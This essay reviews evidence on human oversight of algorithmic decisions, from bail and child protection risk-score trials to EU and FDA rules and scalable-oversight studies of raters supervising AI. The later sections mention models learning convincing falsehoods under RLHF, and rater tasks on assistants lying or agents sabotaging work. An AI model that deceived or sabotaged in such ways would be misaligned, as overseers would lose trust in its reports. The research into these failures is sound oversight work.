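A radiologist's decision doesn't change whether a tumour is there, and biopsies and follow-up eventually reveal most tumours. But a judge's decision affects which outcomes anyone can observe. A person in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have turned up if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Court records show how many released people were arrested again, but not how many of the people in jail the judge could safely have released.

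The goal is also more disputed in courts and child protection than in medicine. Doctors agree that finding a dangerous cancer is good, but people disagree about how much jail time is justified to prevent a possible crime, or when a possible injury to a child justifies an intrusive home visit. The decision-maker also often knows things that the score leaves out, such as what a caller has just said about a child.

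### A bail score in Wisconsin

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple points system, uses age, the current charge and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officials saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

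In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found a way to compare accuracy despite the missing outcomes. They count it as an error to release someone who is then arrested again, or to require bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released without it. The second error can't be observed, but because cases were assigned randomly, both halves should contain the same number of people, N, who would not be arrested again if released.

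Suppose each half has 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge releases 700, of whom 560 are not arrested again. With it, she releases 680, of whom 555 are not arrested again. Let N be the number of people in each half who would avoid a new arrest if released. The judge then requires bail unnecessarily for N − 560 people in the first half and N − 555 in the second. N is unknown but cancels out, so the score adds 5 unnecessary bail decisions. It also cuts releases followed by a new arrest from 140 to 125, so the judge makes 10 fewer errors overall.

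The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. Lawyers in Dane County also saw the score, so some defendants may have heard about it, but this seems unlikely to have changed their later behaviour much.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge followed the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it, but her error rate did not change. The table compares these decisions with those in a later trial in Utah. "Release" means release without cash bail.

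| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | Dane, PSA hidden | Dane, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Judge releases, PSA advises against | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge requires bail, PSA advises release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Neither releases | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

The trial never let the PSA decide alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could work out limits on how it would have done. In the hearings where the PSA was hidden, the judge released 195 people against its recommendation, and their later behaviour is on record. The judge required bail from another 89 despite a PSA recommendation to release them. How they would have behaved without bail is unknown, so the researchers consider every possibility. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the PSA would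 have required more unnecessary bail than the judge if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble.

The PSA alone would have required clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge did. It is uncertain whether it would have made more errors in total, except among non-white defendants, for whom it would have. The data favour the judge over the PSA if one considers an unnecessary bail decision at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, they favour neither. Llama 3, an older language model given the same inputs as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge.

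The full trial also found no benefit. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of people were arrested for a new crime when officials saw the score and 27% when they did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Yet the score did influence decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%.

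Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have predicted poorly, since people rated as high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people rated as low risk. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if they had to post bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have prevented little misbehaviour.

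The measured effect may also depend on how a trial distributes the scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the estimate would have changed if the scored cases had gone to different judges.

### Utah and the limits of predicting risk

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. They were much stricter than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge was more lenient. When the PSA recommended release, the Utah judges required bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the recommendation and 72% if they had.

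Whether this was an improvement depends on more than each person's risk if released. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest without bail. Both would get the same risk score, even if bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% and leave the second one's unchanged. Imai and colleagues therefore propose a "triage score", which would also estimate what happens if the judge intervenes. They divide defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, those who would stay out of trouble only with bail, those who would be arrested again either way, and those whom bail would push into crime.

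No one can observe a defendant's type, because each defendant receives only one decision. To estimate average results, the researchers assume they have accounted for everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. The Dane County comparison did not need such a strong assumption. It is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, though, because the researchers had the judges' files, including the arresting officers' sworn statements.

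Whether judges did better with or without the PSA depended on what the researchers assumed. In general, the more harm the researchers attributed to bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA.

### Judges who overrule a score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined how judges in a US city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

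Studies of this kind cannot observe what detained people would have done if released, so they use differences between judges. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the people a lenient judge releases show how some of those a strict judge detains would have behaved.

These results need not conflict with those from Dane County, because the algorithms, courts and measures were different. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe Angelova and colleagues' measure as the rate of misconduct among released defendants. Their own measure also counts unnecessary bail directly, so a judge could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

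Judges also have reasons to follow or reject a score that are unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in Kentucky and found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the predictions did not. Albright argues that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if it goes wrong.

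Public pressure can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

### When the score itself was wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied child protection staff who take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. A software fault had miscalculated some inputs about families' past contact with child welfare services, so some risk scores were wrong. These errors made it possible to test whether staff would notice bad scores.

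The staff used the tool without following it blindly, and their freedom to overrule it limited the damage. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that they drew on their experience and outside information to send cases for investigation even when the displayed score was low. They could also see the correct history in another data system, whereas radiologists who receive a wrong mark on a mammogram have no corrected version to consult.

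The study used real calls, which makes it more convincing than a laboratory test. But even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child, so resisting the miscalculated scores doesn't prove that staff investigated the right families.

### A trial that measured injuries

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025, revised February 2026) tested whether giving social workers a risk score protects children. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers discuss each report and investigate about 30% of them. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households, with 4,681 children in total, to have the score available to the team or not. The score, from 1 to 20, rated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Teams could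 ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

Hospital records provided an outcome for every child, whether or not anyone had investigated the family. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). Their average on an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), and the share of them in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower.

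The evidence is promising but not conclusive. All six components of the index moved in the right direction, but the researchers had not specified the index or the analysis of the worst 1% in advance. Neither new reports to child protection nor removals from home changed significantly, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

Teams with the tool chose different families to investigate than teams without it. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered slightly less harm than those passed over by teams without the tool. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when teams did not.

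Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a long family history, which left the team more time to consider the new allegation in light of it. Discussion notes give this some support, since teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed over time. The benefit was also concentrated in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

Teams may also have considered how much a visit would help, not just how high the risk was, a distinction Imai and colleagues also draw for bail. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little.

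The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had chosen whom to investigate based only on the scores, taking the 30% of children with the highest. They assumed that children the algorithm passed over would have been no worse off without the visits workers actually made, which favours the algorithm. Even so, teams with the tool appeared to do better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions about the benefit of a visit, although the difference could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills describe this as complementarity, but the trial provides much firmer evidence of augmentation.

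The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, the investigation rate was 60 percentage points higher for Black children with below-median scores than for other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were similar. But only about 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

### Which medical findings recur

As in medicine, people followed only some of the advice. The judge's agreement with the PSA rose from 70% to 76% in Dane County and from 42% to 48% in Utah. The benefit of human judgment also varied greatly between individuals, as it did among radiologists reading chest X-rays, so results from a few people are hard to generalise. Grimon and Mills point out that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial covered only one judge, who could have been among the minority who overrule a score well.

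People usually do better with AI help than without it, but the judge in Dane County did not. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs did best when the person was more accurate than the AI. The child protection trial may fit that pattern, but the Dane County judge gained nothing from the PSA score, even though there was no sign that it was better than she was. This may be because the PSA summarized a record she could already read, while the child protection tool summarized hundreds of details that a team would have had only minutes to find.

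Neither trial showed the AI doing better alone, as AI often does in medicine. But the tools tested were simple formulas that could not use information from the hearing or the caller's allegation, and even Llama 3 had only the PSA's inputs. A model that could use everything the decision-maker knows might do better, and people would have less to add.

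## How can an organisation tell whether human review has any effect?

Researchers in Wisconsin and Colorado measured how a risk score changed people's decisions by randomly showing it in some cases and hiding it in others. An organisation that adds a reviewer to an AI system without such a comparison may go for years without learning whether the reviewer catches anything. Asking the reviewers won't settle whether they are effective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI that writes software with little supervision. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

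### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

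These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes systems for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the second includes medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

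Article 14 lists what reviewers must be able to do, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about overreliance and a working override button, and the radiologists using the system could still approve every result.

American regulators use human review to help decide which software they need to regulate. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January, explains four criteria from a 2016 law. Software that meets all four is not a medical device. The fourth is that the maker must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts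 about the patient and identify any missing data.

Software for urgent decisions fails this test, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review and automation bias increases under time pressure. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary records and test results, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA presentation, also lists alarms for stroke or sepsis as regulated software. Programs that analyse medical images fail a separate criterion, so mammography aids remain devices even if they are easy to check.

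The FDA's test requires that clinicians have the opportunity to review a recommendation. Developers may need to run usability tests, but nobody has to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. In the experiments on explanations, people often followed the AI's wrong answers even when they could see the stated basis for them.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies assume. An agency can then adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. If the algorithm causes harm, blame tends to fall on frontline staff instead of the agency that chose it or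 the company that sold it.

The argument depends on the claim that reviewers fail, since an agency whose reviewers caught most errors could rightly cite them as a safeguard. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence mixed and cite studies in which operators caught automated errors. The child protection staff who resisted miscalculated scores are another example. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the risk and how to reduce it, be in control of her own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may have a stop button and good training but still lack control over her own actions, because the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

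They also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. This partly protects reviewers from the scapegoating that worries Green. A reviewer who had no time to read the file could not have been effective, so it is unfair to blame her for the result.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, criticises the AI Act's assumptions about human judgment but still treats oversight as a necessary safeguard.

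These replies show that review can work, but not that it does work in a particular hospital or benefits office. Green's own proposal also allows that review can work, since it would require an agency to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before adopting the algorithm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts that an organisation can check for its own reviewers.

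### Why an override rate is not enough

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the AI's answer, but an organisation can learn almost nothing from it alone. Suppose three departments use the same AI for a yes-or-no question. In each, the AI gets 970 of 1,000 cases right, and the reviewers override it 20 times.

| | Department A | Department B | Department C |
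|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Right answers spoiled | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Final answers right | 986 | 970 | 952 |
| Correction rate, c | 60% | 33% | 3% |
| Spoiling rate, w | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

Review removes more than half of the errors in Department A, changes nothing overall in B and does harm in C.

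The last row comes from signal detection theory, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, recommend as a way to think about oversight. The reviewer is trying to detect a signal, the AI's error, among many cases without one. Her ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(c) − z(w),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that she overrides right and wrong answers equally often. The measure separates skill from willingness. If a manager tells reviewers to override more, c and w both rise, but d′ stays about the same unless they also get better at recognising errors.

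Department B's reviewers have real skill, since they are about 32 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. But the AI is also right about 32 times as often as it is wrong, so they override about as many right answers as wrong ones. Their review may still be worthwhile by the standard of Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

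Reviewers may also rarely override an AI because it is rarely wrong. If an AI is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time. Green discusses official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping, which could be unfair to such a reviewer. If a manager demanded a 5% override rate as proof of independence, reviewers would override the AI in 50 cases, and at least 30 of those overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

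### Measuring review while it is in use

To calculate c and w, an organisation needs the true answers, including for cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed. Suppose Department A investigates only its 20 overrides. It finds 18 AI errors, all corrected by the reviewers, so the correction rate appears to be 100%. The other 12 errors are among the 980 cases that nobody questioned. A random check of 100 of those would turn up only one or two, so a useful audit needs a large sample or has to be done after the outcomes are known.

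An organisation can record the reviewer's judgment before she sees the AI's, as the English pathologists did with Paige Prostate. This shows whether she agreed with the AI independently or changed her answer to match it. But people who know they will get help may put less work into a first answer.

An organisation can deal with this by hiding the AI's opinion in a random share of cases, if the reviewer knows no help is coming and the software still records what the AI would have advised, as in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations. An invented example shows what a screening service could learn from 1,000 cases with the AI's opinion hidden and 1,000 with it shown.

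| Right answers | When the AI is right (900 cases) | When the AI is wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Reviewer, AI hidden | 765 | 60 | 825 |
| Reviewer, AI shown | 855 | 35 | 890 |

The reviewer gets 65 more cases right when she sees the AI's opinion, but her final decisions are still slightly worse than the AI's own. She corrects 35% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers, a ratio of 7. When an AI is right 90% of the time, that ratio must be above 9 for review to improve on its decisions. The middle column suggests where to look for an improvement. By herself, she could have correctly decided 60 of the 100 cases the AI got wrong, but seeing its answers reduced that number by 25, to 35.

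Hiding the AI from some patients' doctors is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the AI helps. Once a service has good evidence that it helps, the service could hide the AI only at first and show it to doctors before their decision becomes final, although this would make the test less realistic.

Where AI errors are rare or slow to emerge, a service can plant cases that the AI is known to have got wrong. Suppose a screening service reads 500 mammograms a week and its AI misses two cancers per 1,000 women. The service would see about one missed cancer a week, and might not learn which woman had it for two or three years. If it added five old mammograms a week on which the AI had missed a cancer, it would have 260 test cases after a year. If reviewers catch 60% of them, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about 6 percentage points. The women in those images already have their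 diagnoses, so the test puts no one at risk as long as the software removes the planted cases before recall letters go out.

The planted errors should be mistakes that the AI really made, since a crude swap of labels may be much easier to spot. They should include missing marks as well as false ones. The service should also plant old cases that the AI got right, or reviewers could learn that the AI is wrong whenever an old image appears. The planted cases have to be rare, or the test will have the same problem as laboratory studies with unusually many errors or cancers.

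Time per case is easier to record but supports only limited conclusions. If a file takes at least a minute to read and the reviewer approves it in four seconds, she has not read it. A two-minute approval doesn't prove that she read it, and a quick one may be reasonable for an easy case. It is more informative to compare the time reviewers spend on the planted errors with the time they spend on similar cases that the AI got right. If the times are the same, reviewers may not be noticing that anything is wrong.

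How much review a system needs is also worth measuring. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed that the first system needed about a third more review.

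### What a reviewer needs in order to act

A poor correction rate may have little to do with the reviewer's ability. Someone who must review 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". More training would not help a reviewer whose main problem is her workload.

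A reviewer also needs evidence that the AI's output doesn't already contain, like the evidence child protection staff had in their second data system. A benefits officer who sees only an applicant's name and a score has nothing to check the score against, and can override it only by guessing. Planted errors can expose this problem too. If even the best reviewers can't find them with unlimited time, the screen is probably missing information they need.

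Formal authority to disagree may have little effect if reviewers are penalised for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career under a throughput metric, and that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. If approving the AI's answer takes ten seconds and overriding it requires a written justification, a reviewer with a daily quota loses time whenever she disagrees.

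Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues analysed the oversight of an AI used in hiring and identified a risk that two designated overseers would share responsibility without either fully taking it on. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches reduces this risk by requiring separate verification, but only if the second person actually rechecks the match.

Liability can distort decisions even when the reviewer has enough time and information. Let q be the probability, in her own judgment, that the AI is wrong. If both kinds of mistake harm the patient equally, she should override when q is above 50%. But suppose she expects M times as much blame for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it. To minimise her expected blame, she should override only if

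q > M/(1 + M).

If a reviewer expects three times as much blame for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it, she will follow it unless she is more than 75% sure that it is wrong. If she expects more blame for wrongly following it, she will override it too readily. Her decisions depend on the blame she expects, whether or not a court would agree, so her employer can influence them by making clear which departures from the AI's advice it will defend.

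The first answers that reviewers recorded can help reveal such pressure. If a reviewer's first answer was right in more than half of the cases where she initially disagreed with the AI and then gave way, she is giving way too often. The records alone can't show whether she was afraid of blame, short of time or too impressed by the AI, but comparing her results before and after a change in the quota or the liability policy could help separate these causes.

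## Do people still add anything as models grow stronger?

A reviewer has little to correct once the AI is much more accurate than she is, even if she has enough time, evidence and protection from blame. In the fact-checking experiment, the estimated best way to divide cases between people and GPT-5.6 Sol gave people only about one in seven.

This matters to AI developers as well as to hospitals, because human judgments help shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. Raters who can't tell a convincing falsehood from the truth will reward both, and the model may learn to give convincing falsehoods more often. Developers also use human ratings to check finished models, so errors that raters can't see may go unnoticed in testing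 as well as in training. Safety researchers use the terms "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight" for methods that use AI to help people supervise models more capable than themselves.

Researchers can study this problem before AI overtakes the best experts. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes recruiting raters who are worse than the AI at a task and using experts who are better than both to supply the right answers. Three linked studies, all with Rishub Jain as a lead author, used ordinary online raters in this way.

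### Fact-checks at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

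The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them raised this to 80.6%. The researchers then let the AI decide whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the people's vote on the other 280 sentences, 15% of the total. People were right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This combination raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

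The team next tested nine kinds of help on the sentences that the AI was unsure about. Only showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved their average accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did not make them less accurate.

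Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the quotations raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with only a confidence score also misled them. The quotations alone may have been safer because a passage can be genuine and useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

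Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters voted on the 280 uncertain sentences. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference to these more practised raters, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Dividing the cases still helped, with accuracy reaching 90.3%.

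The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably overstates the gain slightly. But other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone, so the benefit did not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### From one task to many

The gain almost disappeared when the researchers moved beyond fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini to 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. After dropping one set that was too easy for the AI, they used part of the data to choose thresholds and tested them on the remaining 952 questions.

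The AI got 68.9% of these questions right, and the people's vote got 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%. That 0.4-point gain is about four questions, and it is weak evidence that dividing them helps, because the team estimates that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect so small.

People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so they could have improved on its accuracy, but those questions were hard to identify. In the DeepMind study, people did better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low. Here, on the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

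Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

A second method broke each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with some factual questions and long texts, but not with detecting deception. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

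### What happens to people's corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied tasks closer to supervising an AI. Raters judged, among other things, whether an assistant had lied, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether an agent was sabotaging its work. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items. Three people answered each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The table compares unassisted people with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

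| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity and the 15.5% the risk. A perfect choice between the two answers would reach the selection ceiling of 78.0%. A real selection rule improves on Sonnet only if the cases it sends to people include more of the opportunity than of the risk, which is the c/w condition applied to those cases.

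The opportunity would have been 21.7% if people's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, but the errors overlapped considerably. Sonnet's errors overlapped even more with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and either model. In seven of the eight collections of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. On one type of household task, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

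AI assistance removed many of these corrections. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument, in random order and without confidence scores. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong by itself and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 61.7%.

In a second condition, Gemini prepared the subtasks. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people's accuracy on the cases Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

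For example, in one item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Three other raters, who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, all called the report deceptive, though they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

Choosing between the collected human and AI answers captured little of the possible gain in accuracy. The team tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

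Some rules for choosing between human and model answers did help slightly. One compared three human raters with five runs of Sonnet and followed whichever group agreed more. Across all the test items, it scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect choice between the two on every item. The rule failed when Sonnet was consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, it rejected 39 correct human answers because all five Sonnet runs agreed on the wrong one.

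The raters behind these figures were crowd workers, and specialists might correct more. The conditions ran as separate studies with no record of random assignment, so differences between raters may explain part of the fall in corrections. However, Jain and colleagues found similar harm among groups drawn from one pool, so those differences are less likely to explain the whole fall. The benchmark answers came from Sonnet and Gemini working alone and were not always the advice that raters saw. On the two sets of factual questions, the benchmark models could search the web but the assistants could not.

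Most importantly, the team chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect AI leaves too few errors to study. The 12.7% therefore doesn't estimate what people could add to oversight in general. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people could still correct 36.7% of its errors, always choosing whichever answer was right would raise accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

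### Is human review becoming a net cost?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue against keeping a human reviewer. They say AI alone is likely to do better than doctors at the cognitive parts of medicine, whether or not the doctors use AI, and they expect it to be ready for some, perhaps many, workflows by 2030. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

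They argue that experts tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and that deskilling makes these overrides worse. They cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the human, and a review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for physician-AI teams over AI alone. The second result supports a weaker claim than their conclusion, because physicians' review of the AI's output may do no harm even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

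*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that human review can lower accuracy when the AI is stronger. Workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Assistance still raised their accuracy by 21 points, but GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the workers it assisted. Workers assisted by Llama 3.1, a weaker model, were about as accurate as the model alone. In simulations, a better level of trust raised assisted accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama.

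Other 2026 studies give mixed results. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 alone did far better than the doctors who used it. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, AI alone and physicians with AI received almost identical quality scores, 33.80 and 33.62, compared with 28.97 for physicians alone. That study had only five cases, so it could easily have missed a difference between AI alone and physicians with AI.

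*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against a party who has not responded to a claim, found that people working with AI did better than either alone. Unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. With the AI's help, they were generally more accurate than it was and caught most of its mistakes.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found an even larger gain when people answered questions with the help of more than one AI. People alone got just over a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got just over half. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on each team, chosen with hindsight. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses, so people contributed mostly by recognising a good answer, which can be much easier than producing one. This is an exception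 to the pattern in the meta-analysis, but a radiologist who sees only one AI's verdict has no second answer to compare it with.

Because people make different errors from AI, their judgments may also be more useful if the AI cannot influence them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a person approves the final choice. Across more than 50,000 human decisions, this method did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people were no better than a coin flip. This supports keeping human judgments independent, though outperforming people with AI advice is a lower standard than outperforming the AI alone.

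Another weakness of the JAMA argument is that someone still has to tell the AI what is wrong when the doctor is removed. BJGP Life, a website for general practitioners, describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work through medical scenarios. These participants identified the relevant conditions less often than people using their usual sources, but the models did much better when the researchers gave them the same cases directly. An AI's score on a complete written case is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform with a patient who leaves things out.

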